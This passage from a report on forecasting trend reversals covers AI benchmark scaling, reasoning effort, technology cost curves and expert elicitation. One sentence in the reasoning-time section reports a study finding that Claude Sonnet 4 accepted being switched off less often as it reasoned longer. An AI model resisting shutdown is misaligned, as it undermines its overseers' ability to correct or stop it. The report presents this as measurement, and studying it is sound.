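The formula fit well on 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%. Lourie and colleagues put the other 28 (61%) into five groups: scores that fell with scale, scores that went up and down, scores too noisy to fit closely, scores with no trend, and scores that stayed low and then jumped. Not all of these are reversals. Sudden jumps make extrapolation unreliable, but they are still increases, so a forecaster who assumed only that scores would rise would have been right where the fitted formula was wrong.

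Much of the irregularity came from how researchers ran the tests. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study with different prompts and model designs. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, went up and down with scale in Gadre and colleagues' version, which had fewer answer choices, but improved steadily in the second study. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second study because its models covered too narrow a range of prediction error. The text used to measure that error also matters. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two large collections of web text, and on one question-answering task, which collection was better depended on whether they measured prediction error on computer code or web pages.

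These reversals are therefore often products of the metric, and later work suggests how to avoid some of them. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that pretraining loss tracks capability across changes in scale and architecture as long as the pretraining data stay the same. Forecasters therefore also have to hold the data fixed, because it is much safer to assume that lower loss means better scores when the models learned from the same text.

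### Reasoning time

Users can often set how long a reasoning model works before it answers. Gema and colleagues tested nine models on tasks designed to find out when longer reasoning makes performance worse. In one set-up, they asked for a specific amount of reasoning, up to 16,384 tokens (pieces of words), and told the model to use all of it. In the other, they let each model decide how long to reason, collected five answers to every question and ranked them from shortest to longest.

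In the simplest task, models read that someone has an apple and an orange, then some irrelevant mathematics, and had to say how many fruits the person has. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right with little or no reasoning, and 85% to 90% with long reasoning. When DeepSeek R1 chose how long to reason and faced five distractions, its accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable. In another task, the models had to predict students' grades from their habits. With longer reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Adding a few solved examples removed the decline for every model except o3-mini.

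Asking for a set budget gives better evidence than ranking answers by length. Ranking keeps the question fixed, but an attempt that goes wrong early may run long because of the error. Set budgets avoid most of this problem. On logic puzzles, accuracy fell with length for all nine models when they chose the length themselves, but it rose or fluctuated for most of them with set budgets.

The effect of longer reasoning can differ between models even on the same questions. When Gema and colleagues asked models whether they minded being switched off, the share of answers accepting it fell from 60% to 47% as Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned longer, but rose from 72% to 76% for o3.

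The reversals were also hard to find on tasks that weren't designed to produce them. Gema and colleagues saw no strong trend in either direction on four standard arithmetic benchmarks, one of which contained irrelevant information. When they replaced the mathematical distractions with irrelevant remarks about philosophy or psychology, accuracy dropped by at most 2 points.

In 2026 researchers have found similar reversals in ordinary use, usually at the highest settings:

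- *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that maximum effort lowered accuracy for DeepSeek V4 Pro on a set of graduate-level science questions and for GPT-5.2 on a coding benchmark.
- *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tested whether models can work out what context-dependent words refer to. Accuracy fell at three steps up in effort, one each for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On the same test GPT-5.2 went from 0.156 with no reasoning to 0.942 at its highest setting.
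- On ten legal tasks, *Parthenon Law* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 improved from medium to high effort and then got worse at the top setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better at medium than at either low or high, and slightly better still at maximum.

Declines in the middle of the range often reverse. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 scored 79.7%, 72.3%, 86.3%, 96.7% and 97.3% on one benchmark as effort rose through five settings. The confidence intervals around the first two scores overlap widely, so the dip may not be real. The same study used 44 coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, where each task is worth 2.3 points and a correct solution that costs more than $5 counts as a failure. Under that rule, a model's score can fall because its correct solutions became too expensive, which makes the decline a result of the metric.

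In other tests, extra effort helped. In *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a benchmark of spatial tasks for AI agents, Claude Opus 5 finished 35.0% of 180 tasks at low effort and 50.6% at maximum, with gains at every step. In *ReasonLab* (2026), an eightfold increase in the reasoning budget raised four models' scores on multiple-choice questions by 0.5 to 2.1 points. Those models used only 7% to 20% of the larger budget on average, so the size of the budget is not a measure of how much they reasoned.

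A plausible explanation for these results is that each problem has a useful length of reasoning, beyond which a model is more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that is merely wasteful from reasoning that turns a correct answer into an incorrect one. According to *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), the harm starts at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and about 8,000 on hard ones. If so, still more reasoning won't undo the decline on a given problem, but the decline starts later on harder problems. Accuracy can therefore rise steadily on a benchmark of hard problems over the same range of effort in which it falls on an easy one.

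### Successive releases

A drop between successive releases is not a controlled result. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* (April 2025) contains a well-known example. OpenAI tested the two new models and their predecessor, o1, on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, and measured how often each model answered correctly and how often it hallucinated, or made something up. *21st April 2025* (Willison, 2025) reprints the results and notes that OpenAI had shared no further details of the test.

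| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

The last column is calculated by subtraction, assuming that both rates are shares of all the questions. If so, o3 declined to answer far less often than o1, and had more right answers and more wrong ones. Whether o3 did worse overall depends on the penalty for errors. If a right answer earns one point, o3 scores higher than o1 only when a wrong answer loses less than about 0.7 points. The reversal is therefore partly a result of the metric, but o3 was also wrong more often when it did answer, about 36% of the time compared with about 25% for o1. The smaller o4-mini did worse than o1 on both rates, so it scores lower whatever the penalty for errors.

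*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) reports a milder case. It tests judgement on long tasks at four levels, from questions already answered in the record of the work so far to questions that take more work to settle. GPT-5.6 Sol scored below its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on the two hardest levels (44.6% against 48.2%, and 21.7% against 23.2%) and above it on the other two. The percentages fit 56 questions at one of the hard levels and 69 at the other, so the drops would be only two questions and one question, which is no evidence of a decline.

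### One benchmark or an average of many

The 11.1% above is a share of learning curves, each covering many sizes of training set, while the 3.6% is a share of comparisons between two models on one category of question. Neither rate applies directly to the next frontier model on a particular benchmark, but both suggest that a drop in performance on a single narrow task is uncommon, though not shocking.

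A model's average score across many tasks is much less likely to fall than its score on any one task. Suppose that a larger model gains 3 points on the average task, and that the gain varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If the gains follow a normal distribution, the score on any one task has an 11.5% chance of falling. The chance that at least one of ten independent tasks falls is 71%, but the chance that their average falls is less than 1 in 10,000.

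Averaging gives less protection on real tasks because they aren't independent. If the gains on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.3, the chance that the ten-task average falls rises to 2.4%, and adding more tasks can't bring it below 1.4%. Consistent with this, Saxena and colleagues found that the largest model in a family had the best or nearly the best overall score on most benchmarks. One exception was BLINK, whose 14 categories all test visual perception. The 4-billion-parameter Molmo 2 scored 63.5% on it overall, and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 59.3%. The ten prize tasks that Wei and colleagues averaged are an extreme case, because the contest had selected each of them for showing a decline, and their average fell before it rose.

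A forecaster can assume the direction of a trend with some confidence for a broad index, provided that its tasks are varied and nobody chose them for their trends. For one narrow benchmark, a reasonable starting point is roughly a 5% to 10% chance that the larger model scores lower. That chance should be higher if the questions have a tempting wrong answer, or if the comparison is between two of a model's highest reasoning settings.

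## Technology costs that were expected to fall and rose

The claim that costs fall as a technology matures has a much longer record than any claim about AI, but it holds for fewer technologies than people often suppose. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. Coal, oil and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago, and carbon capture hasn't become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. A smaller group has improved at a steady rate for decades, around 10% a year for solar panels and batteries and 40% to 50% for transistors and optical fibers. The costs of a few technologies, such as nuclear power, have risen.

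A forecaster who assumes falling costs can therefore be wrong about the technology, or be right about it and still see costs rise for several years in a row. Forecasters can calculate the chance of such a run.

### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

yearly change in log cost = μ + noise

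The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. The noise is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation K (not the K that stood for cost in Wright's formula). In a random walk, each year's change starts from the level the previous year reached, so the effect of a bad year lasts, whereas a straight line fitted through the log costs implies that costs will return to the line.

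After τ years the total change is μτ plus the sum of τ shocks. If the shocks are independent their variances add up to τK², so the standard deviation of the total is K√τ. Cost is higher than at the start whenever the total change is above zero, which has probability

P(cost is higher after τ years) = Φ(μτ / (K√τ)) = Φ(μ√τ / K)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The drift builds up in proportion to time but the noise only with its square root, so over a long enough period the drift dominates.

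For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond estimate μ = −0.10 and K = 0.15 from data up to 2013. With these values, costs fall by an average of just under 10% a year, and in about two thirds of years the change is between a 22% fall and a 5% rise. The formula gives a 25% chance that modules cost more after one year, 7% after five years and 2% after ten. But there is about a 95% chance that costs rise in at least one of those ten years, so a rise in a single year is only weak evidence that the trend has ended.

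Applying the formula to other technologies in their data gives very different answers.

| Technology | μ | K | Chance cost is higher after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| DRAM (computer memory) | −0.45 | 0.38 | 12% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 25% | 7% | 2% |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | −0.04 | 0.05 | 21% | 4% | 0.6% |
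| Primary aluminum | −0.02 | 0.08 | 40% | 29% | 21% |
| Nuclear electricity (US) | +0.13 | 0.22 | 72% | 91% | 97% |

Aluminum got cheaper over the period, but so slowly that a prediction of a lower price in ten years would be wrong about one time in five.

All of these figures are too confident, because the formula treats μ and K as known. If a forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes, the variance of the forecast error is

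K² · (τ + τ²/m)

and the second term takes over at long horizons. Shocks also carry over. Farmer and Lafond got the best match to past forecast errors by assuming that 63% of one year's shock feeds into the next year's change as well. The difference is large for their main example, the chance that solar modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. The simple formula puts it at 0.3%. Adding the uncertainty about the drift, with 33 yearly changes to estimate it from, raises it to 1.3%, and adding the carry-over raises it to about 5%, which is the figure they published.

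Short records make this much worse. With the same μ and K but only five yearly changes to estimate the drift from, which is about as many as most AI series have, the chance of a higher cost never drops below about 7% at any horizon, even before including carry-over.

### How the forecasts did

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data available at a past date and comparing the forecast with what happened. They used only six years of data for each forecast, to get as many forecasts as possible, and made 6,391 for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon about as the model predicted. Without the carry-over of shocks, the model predicted squared errors about half the size of the real ones. Beyond about 11 years, costs tended to fall slightly less than forecast. Forecasts also improved as the data used for each one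 increased from 4 yearly changes to 16, as one would expect if each technology's drift is fairly stable.

These were all improving technologies. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant decline, including nuclear electricity. They judged this from each technology's full history, which a forecaster at the time wouldn't have had. So the assumption of falling costs was doubtful or wrong for a fifth of the original technologies. The share is probably higher outside this dataset, since much of the data comes from published studies of cost declines. Many of the remaining series are for chemicals and come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, published just before the oil shocks raised the price of the raw materials. Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues, in *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*,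 list data selection bias and overfitting among the practices that make technology forecasts unreliable.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, ran the same kind of test on experience curves, using 51 of the 53 technologies. They gave the experience curve a head start by feeding each hindcast the true future production, which a real forecaster has to guess. Even so, it did only slightly better than a plain time trend. Cumulative production grows smoothly even when yearly production jumps around, and if its logarithm grows by a constant r each year, the two methods are equivalent:

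μ = ω · r

where ω is the slope of log cost against log cumulative production. For solar modules, in a somewhat longer series, r is 0.318 and ω is −0.380, which gives a drift of −0.121. That is what Lafond and colleagues measured directly.

This agreement doesn't establish why costs fall. Making more panels may make them cheaper, but cheaper panels also sell better, so output would rise as costs fell even if nobody learned anything from production. The distinction matters to a government that wants to push costs down by subsidizing production, but a forecaster who expects business as usual can ignore it.

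Way and colleagues applied experience curves to solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolyzers (machines that split water into hydrogen and oxygen). Most later costs for solar, wind and batteries were within the 95% forecast intervals. The electrolyzer forecasts relied on a short, volatile history and were less accurate, but their intervals were wide enough to reflect this.

In a set of 2,905 projections from large energy-economy models, the investment cost of solar systems fell by an average of 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and by less than 6% a year in every projection. The actual rate was 15%. After ten years, a 2.6% annual decline leaves 77% of the original cost and a 15% decline leaves 20%, so the average projection had the direction right but was too high by a factor of nearly four. One reason is that modelers had set minimum costs, and actual costs fell below several of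 them.

Model-based forecasts predicted the size of cost changes more accurately than expert elicitation in a 2021 comparison by Meng and colleagues, according to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*. However, *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) notes that every method in that comparison predicted slower cost reductions than actually occurred.

### Nuclear reactors

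Nuclear power is the clearest example of a technology whose cost rose when it was expected to fall. Farmer and Lafond note that nuclear electricity has generally become two or three times as expensive since the first plants opened, and that for several decades forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three.

In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke attributes much of the US increase to safety rules that changed during construction. Reactors that were under construction at the time of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania and finished afterward had a median construction cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants. They also took 2.2 times as long to build, because regulators applied new requirements to them partway through. A chart in the American Enterprise Institute's version of the article shows costs reaching nearly $11,000 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars,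 with construction lasting about 13 to 17 years. Several economists have proposed another explanation, that experience itself raised costs. As vendors learned, they designed bigger and more complex reactors, which took longer to build and needed closer supervision.

These are "overnight" costs, meaning what a plant would cost if it were built overnight, with no interest during construction. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object to relying on them, and the objection matters most when construction slows down. If a utility spends evenly over the construction period and pays 8% interest, the interest adds about 28% to the cost of a plant that takes 6 years to build and about 76% to one that takes 13. If construction time rises from 6 to 13 years, a 2.8-fold rise in overnight cost therefore becomes a rise of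 about 3.8-fold in the owner's total cost.

Conditions in France favored falling nuclear costs. Regulation was fairly stable, and planners ordered long series of standard designs because they expected scale and repetition to lower costs. Grubler, who co-wrote the reply, estimated in 2010 that construction cost per megawatt, after inflation, was 3.5 times as high for reactors installed after 1990 as for those of 1974. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* uses construction costs that the Cour des Comptes, the French national audit court, made public in 2012, and concludes that earlier studies had overestimated the escalation. Costs fell as builders repeated the same size and type of reactor, but rose when France moved to larger ones.

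In the French program, costs fell with each reactor built to the same design but rose across the program as a whole. The invented AI models had the same problem, since compute helped within each year but seemed to hurt in the pooled data. A forecaster in 1975 could have been right that repetition lowers costs and still wrongly predicted that national costs would fall, because the next reactor on order was not a copy of the last one.

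Researchers disagree about how far the rise in nuclear construction costs generalizes across countries. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarizes a study of 349 reactors in seven countries and says its findings differ greatly from the usual account. Pielke uses international comparisons to argue that particular institutions and rules cause the escalation. Koomey and his coauthors object that the 349-reactor study uses selectively chosen data and ignores problems with the French figures. There is no serious doubt that costs rose in the United States, and even the more favorable French analysis accepts that the larger reactors cost more. It is unclear how much of the escalation a country can avoid. The usual example of a country that avoided it is South Korea, where costs seem to have fallen with local experience.

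### Solar modules, wind turbines and transistors

Solar modules had a much milder reversal. A shortage of purified silicon held prices up from roughly 2004 to 2008, and prices began falling again once new silicon plants opened. At the usual rate of decline, the price should have fallen by a third in those four years. The random-walk formula gives a 9% chance that the price is no lower after four years. The 33-year record contains eight separate four-year periods, so the chance of at least one such episode is about a half, and the shortage was no reason to give up on the trend. This check is partly circular, because K = 0.15 was estimated from data that include the shortage. Farmer and Lafond point out that the size of this departure from the trend makes their solar forecast so wide.

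The rise in US wind turbine prices is harder to explain as noise. Prices roughly doubled between 2002 and 2008, from about $750 to about $1,500 per kilowatt, as turbines got larger, materials became more expensive, the dollar weakened and manufacturers raised their margins. A doubling in six years is practically impossible under the parameters of the Danish series in the table, so the noise in Danish prices was a poor guide to the risk in the United States.

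Prices came down again, and Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, find that wind turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year on average since 1980. But they found no decline in the other costs of a wind farm, such as foundations, installation and permits. For solar, both the panels and the other costs fell by about 12% a year. They attribute the difference to turbines getting bigger, which produced much of the saving but made them harder to install, while solar panels have stayed about the same size.

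If one part of a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year and the rest stays flat, the total falls more slowly each year. Suppose a wind farm's turbines cost $700 per kilowatt, falling 4% a year, and everything else costs a constant $700 per kilowatt. The total falls by 2% in the first year. After 25 years the turbines cost about $250 per kilowatt and the total is falling by only 1.1% a year. Someone who fitted a single exponential to the early totals would forecast too large a decline, and would probably conclude that innovation had stalled even though turbine costs were still falling 4% a year.

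Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that the cost of wind power will approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour, reaching $43 in 2050, while solar falls to about $8. Way and colleagues, including Farmer, criticized the cost floors in energy-economy models as having no empirical support. Those modelers assumed a minimum, whereas Baumgärtner and Farmer base theirs on a component whose cost has not changed in decades. Their floor is still an extrapolation, and it would no longer hold if someone found a cheaper way to install turbines.

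The 2050 figure for solar also depends on whether costs fall with time or with cumulative production. At current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all useful energy by about 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. If costs fall with cumulative production, that slowdown raises the figure from $8 to between $12 and $15.

Financing costs also seemed to be falling dependably until the trend turned. The share of an investment that a renewable plant must pay back each year fell by about 1% a year in most countries between the 1990s and 2020 because interest rates were falling. It has not kept falling since rates jumped in 2022. Forecasters could not have predicted this change from experience in building solar farms.

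Transistors have the lowest estimated chance of a cost rise in the table, at 2% in any one year. But estimates that circulate in the chip industry suggest that the cost per transistor has stayed about flat since the 28-nanometer generation of the early 2010s, though some chipmakers dispute them. Cost per transistor is the price of a processed silicon wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. If a new generation fits 1.3 times as many transistors on a wafer that costs 1.5 times as much, each transistor costs 15% more. Moore's law can therefore continue while the fall in cost associated with it stops. A random walk with constant drift can't represent this change, because ten flat years are nearly impossible under the old parameters.

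### Whose experience counts

An experience curve needs a count of units produced, so the analyst has to decide which units to count. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) shows how much this choice matters for electrolyzers. The two main commercial types, alkaline and proton exchange membrane (PEM), use different materials and manufacturing processes. By the end of 2024, the world had installed about 22.6 gigawatts of alkaline capacity and 1.1 gigawatts of PEM.

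If each doubling of capacity cuts the cost of the core unit, the stack, by 20%, halving the cost takes 3.1 doublings, or 8.6 times the starting capacity. If the cost of PEM stacks falls only as PEM capacity grows, the starting point is 1.1 gigawatts, the target is about 9, and buyers spend about $3 billion to bring the cost from $600 to $300 per kilowatt. If the cost depends on the combined capacity of both types, the starting point is nearly 24 gigawatts, the target is about 200, and buyers spend $60 billion. The rate of improvement and the direction of the trend are the same in both cases.

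When each type learns separately, PEM progresses quickly only because its starting count is so small. That doesn't show that separate learning is cheaper, because each type has to pay for its own doublings. If Chinese and Western manufacturers don't learn from one another either, there are four sets of doublings to pay for. Shared learning has an odd implication too, since PEM stacks would get cheaper even if manufacturers made and sold only alkaline ones.

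The projected cost of the rest of the plant, including pumps, engineering and construction, also depends on whether experience stays within a country or spreads worldwide. These parts make up most of the plant's cost, and Atouife and Jenkins assume it falls 10% with each doubling. If experience stays within a country, the United States would have to build about 54 gigawatts, for $64 billion, to bring these costs down to $1,000 per kilowatt. If it spreads worldwide, reaching that level would take about 189 gigawatts and $224 billion, but other countries would pay for much of it, and American costs would fall even if the United States built nothing. In the US case, the choices about stacks and the rest of the plant together change the projected cost of hydrogen by up to about $0.75 a kilogram, compared with a cost of around $1 a kilogram for hydrogen from natural gas.

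They recommend running several versions instead of picking one. That seems right for a new technology, because early data rarely distinguish between the versions, and a forecaster who uses only one will report a range that is far too narrow.

### Prices in AI

The price of getting an answer from an AI model also has parts that can move in opposite directions:

price of an answer = chip time per answer × price of chip time

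Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score, with a median of 50. The data track the lowest price so far, which cannot rise, so only the pace is informative. The pace is also very uncertain. Over two years, a factor of 9 a year compounds to 81, and a factor of 900 compounds to 810,000.

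A median price decline of 50-fold per year corresponds to a drift of −3.9 in Farmer and Lafond's terms, compared with −0.84 for DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in their data. They also found that noise (K) increases with the speed of improvement and is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the size of the drift. If that relationship held for AI, the lowest price available for a fixed capability would have about a 10% chance of being higher a year later, about the same as for a technology with a drift of −0.5. This extrapolates far beyond their data, but it is a reason not to treat a very steep decline as a guarantee that the price will fall over the next twelve months.

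The price of renting AI chips has both fallen and risen. In June 2025 Amazon's cloud business cut its on-demand price for Nvidia's H100 chips by up to 44%. In January 2026 it raised the price of reserved blocks of time on the newer H200 by about 15%. Rental prices depend on how scarce the chips are as well as on what they cost to make, so forecasters can't use an experience curve for chip manufacturing to predict them over a year or two.

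Memory prices rose much more. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM roughly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, as data centers bought more memory and manufacturers shifted production toward the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. With the drift and noise in the table, a doubling of DRAM prices over a year is three standard deviations above the trend and should happen about once in 700 years. Memory has a long history of gluts and shortages, which suggests that normally distributed noise understates how far prices can jump when supply is short.

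Increases like these don't necessarily make a given capability more expensive. If chip time costs 15% more and a new model needs a tenth as much of it, producing the same answer costs almost 90% less. But a seller short of chips may keep the saving and leave the customer's price unchanged.

The direction of costs is least certain for agents running frontier tasks, because the tasks keep getting longer. At the pace Faisal reports, the time horizon grows about tenfold a year. If an agent's token use grows in proportion to task length, the price per token has to fall tenfold a year just to keep the cost of the longest feasible job constant. Agents also tend to reread their earlier work, so token use can grow faster than task length. Epoch AI's range of 9 to 900 doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because it covers only scores that some model has already reached.

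## Asking experts for directions and numbers

The cost of a frontier task has no long record to extrapolate, and its components push it in opposite directions. In cases like this, forecasters usually ask specialists, who can give a direction ("this cost will fall"), a number ("it will fall 40% by 2030") or both. Most published elicitations have asked directly for a number. When researchers have checked those numbers, they have often found large errors, even when the direction was right.

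### Getting the direction first

The procedure below records a direction before anyone mentions a number, because a numerical forecast already implies a direction. Someone who forecasts that a cost of $100 today will be $80 has assumed a fall, perhaps without ever considering whether the cost might rise.

1. Write the claim with its outcome, its driver, what stays fixed and the range, and give every expert the same wording.
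2. Ask for the sign, and allow "no clear direction" as an answer.
3. Ask what would flip it. An expert who expects the price of a fixed capability to fall might add "unless chips are scarce".
4. Ask how likely the sign is to be right over the stated range and period.
5. Only now ask for a number, as a median and a range.
6. Have at least two raters, working separately from written rules, code each expert's answer as "rises", "falls" or "unclear".
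7. Discard any direction on which the experts or the raters disagree, and forecast that series without a directional prior.

*The future(s) of unpaid work*, a study that asked experts how far machines could take over housework, distinguishes coders from forecasters. Coders sort material by a fixed scheme, often several in parallel so that researchers can measure their consistency, while forecasters are supposed to use their own judgement. The experts are forecasters, and the raters in step 6 are coders. If the raters start forecasting, two who share a view of AI will agree with each other whatever the expert wrote.

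Raw agreement can be misleading when nearly every series goes the same way, as the raters in studies of causal forces (the pressures pushing a series up or down) can also find. Suppose two raters each code 90% of AI series as "rises" and the rest as "falls". They would agree on 82% of the series by luck alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

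A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the two raters agree on 85% of the series, κ is only 0.17.

Keeping only the directions that all the experts agree on makes those directions more reliable, especially if the experts' mistakes are independent. Three people who each get the direction right 80% of the time, independently, are unanimous on 52% of series and right about 98.5% of those. If half of each person's errors instead come from a mistaken belief that all three share, they are unanimous on 73% of series but right about only 86% of those. Choosing experts from different fields is therefore worthwhile, even if they agree on fewer directions.

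The answers to steps 4 and 5 should also be consistent. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that a cost will fall, then gives a median change of −10% and an 80% range from −36% to +16%. Under a normal distribution, these numbers imply a 31% chance that the cost rises. The interviewer should point out the conflict and ask which answer the expert would rather change.

### How experts' numbers have done on energy costs

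The most direct comparison of experts with models is *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021), which found that the models forecast energy costs better. It compared the costs observed in 2019 with the forecasts that would have been made for that year at various earlier dates, up to ten years before. The models extrapolated past costs against either time or cumulative production. The six technologies were nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and the two main types of electrolyzer, according to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*

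The models' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' medians were also closer to the observed cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account by CMCC, the Italian climate research center where one of the researchers worked.

Expert and model forecasts were both too cautious. In five of the six cases, the median forecast was above what the technology cost in 2019. If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, and the technologies were independent, at least five of the six would be too high about 11% of the time. But the same climate policies and surge in investment affected most of the technologies, so the five misses are closer to one independent observation than to five. Meng and colleagues suggest that policy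 and market changes across the energy sector made costs fall faster than history implied. They also caution that six technologies are too few to show that models beat experts in general.

Narrow ranges made the experts' errors worse. Meng and colleagues found that expert forecasts of the costs of ten technologies in 2030 generally had narrower ranges than model forecasts. Those forecasts can't be checked yet, but the narrowness is a bad sign because experts' earlier ranges often missed. A well-calibrated 90% range should miss one time in ten, so three or more misses across six independent technologies should happen less than 2% of the time.

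Overconfidence is hard to correct after the fact because surveys differ so much. Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini (2017), in *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence*, had to standardize the answers of 169 experts from 16 elicitations before they could compare them. All the surveys covered the 2030 costs of nuclear power, solar power, carbon capture or two uses of biomass. The choice of experts and how the questions are asked can both bias the results, which is another reason to write down the selection rule and the wording before starting.

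Wind power offers a rarer check because researchers surveyed specialists in both 2015 and 2020. The 2015 group expected costs to fall by about 35% to 41% by 2050. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that costs fell far more over the next five years than the group had predicted. The 2020 group forecast a further fall of 37% to 49% by 2050, or roughly 1.5% to 2% a year. The percentages were similar but the starting point was much lower, so the 2020 group expected 2050 costs to be half of what the 2015 group had expected. The experts had the direction right both times, but their numbers mostly followed the cost at the time of each survey.

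For geothermal power, even the direction of the cost trend is in doubt. The International Energy Agency used expert elicitation in 2024 to project that costs could fall by up to 80% by 2035. If each doubling of capacity cut costs by 20%, an 80% fall would take more than seven doublings, or about 150 times the cumulative capacity. But *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* estimates that the cost of conventional plants has risen by about 20% with each doubling. The 90% interval for that rise is 3% to 41%, based on cost data for 206 of the 514 plants ever built. The two findings don't flatly contradict each other, because the optimism is largely about newer drilling techniques, but the historical record doesn't support that optimism.

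The same study interviewed 51 specialists, whose explanations are more useful than a cost forecast would have been. Developers use the best sites first, so later plants have to drill into cooler or deeper rock. Drilling crews learn things about the local geology that don't help them elsewhere, and permits vary from place to place. In the United States, where developers often work in large, uniform formations and can draw on the oil and gas industry, the estimated trend is instead an 18% fall in costs per doubling, though the data give only about 70% confidence that costs fell at all. A forecaster who asked step 3's question would get something like "costs fall while developers stay in the same formation, and rise as they move to worse ones", which gives two directions and a rule for choosing between them.

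### Asking experts about things they can judge

Two hybrid methods are designed to use experts' knowledge while relying less on their cost estimates. One alternates between technical specialists and people who know about policy and the adoption of technology, and combines their judgements. It uses both groups because people who understand a reactor or a solar cell may know little about regulation, interest rates or public opinion, all of which have moved costs as much as engineering has. In a pilot study, forecasters briefed on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than forecasters who had no help.

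Wider ranges are an improvement if the usual ones are too narrow. But the pilot measured the ranges' width, not their accuracy, and people can widen a range without forecasting any better. In 1970, a briefing on how US reactor rules might change during construction would have been useful mainly for alerting forecasters that costs might rise.

The other hybrid doesn't ask experts for costs at all. Sievert, Schmidt and Steffen (2024), in *Considering technology characteristics to project future costs of direct air capture*, start from the observation that simple, standardized products such as solar panels get cheaper quickly with experience, while complex plants that need a new design for each site improve slowly or not at all. Their method has four steps:

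1. Split the technology into components.
2. Have experts rate each component's design complexity and its need for customization.
3. Give each component the range of cost-decline rates seen in mature technologies with similar ratings.
4. Project each component's cost as production grows, and add them up.

Suppose a plant costs $1,000 per unit of capacity, with $600 for standardized equipment and $400 for site-specific construction. If the equipment's rating corresponds to a 20% cost decline per doubling and the construction's rating to no decline, five doublings reduce the equipment cost to about $197 and the total to $597. Applying the 20% decline to the whole plant would give $328. Experts only have to judge which parts are complex and which are standardized, and the rates come from data.

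Sievert and colleagues checked the method on concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, and the geothermal study reports that the projected cost ranges overlapped with the actual costs by 83% to 100%. This is encouraging, but the test is not very hard, because it covers three technologies, wide ranges overlap with almost any outcome, and people who rate solar panels now already know how cheap they became.

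For direct air capture (machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air), the method gives costs of $341, $374 and $371 per ton for three designs once capacity reaches a billion tons a year. The 90% ranges are $226–$544, $281–$579 and $230–$835. These ranges overlap too much to show which design is cheapest, and a survey that gave three well-separated estimates with narrow ranges would probably have been overconfident.

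The geothermal researchers used the same approach for newer kinds of plant. Eleven experts rated each type, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 1 to 3, where lower values suggest faster cost declines.

| Type of plant | Project design complexity | Need for customization |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional (natural hot water) | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Enhanced (fractured rock) | 2.5 | 2.4 |
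| Closed-loop (sealed pipes) | 2.4 | 2.2 |

By these ratings, the new designs are at most slightly easier to standardize than the old one, and they are more complex. The researchers conclude that rapid worldwide cost declines are unlikely, and they doubt the 80% projection. With so few raters, gaps of one or two tenths mean little, but none of the designs in the table is close to a solar panel in simplicity or ease of standardization.

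### Forecasts of AI

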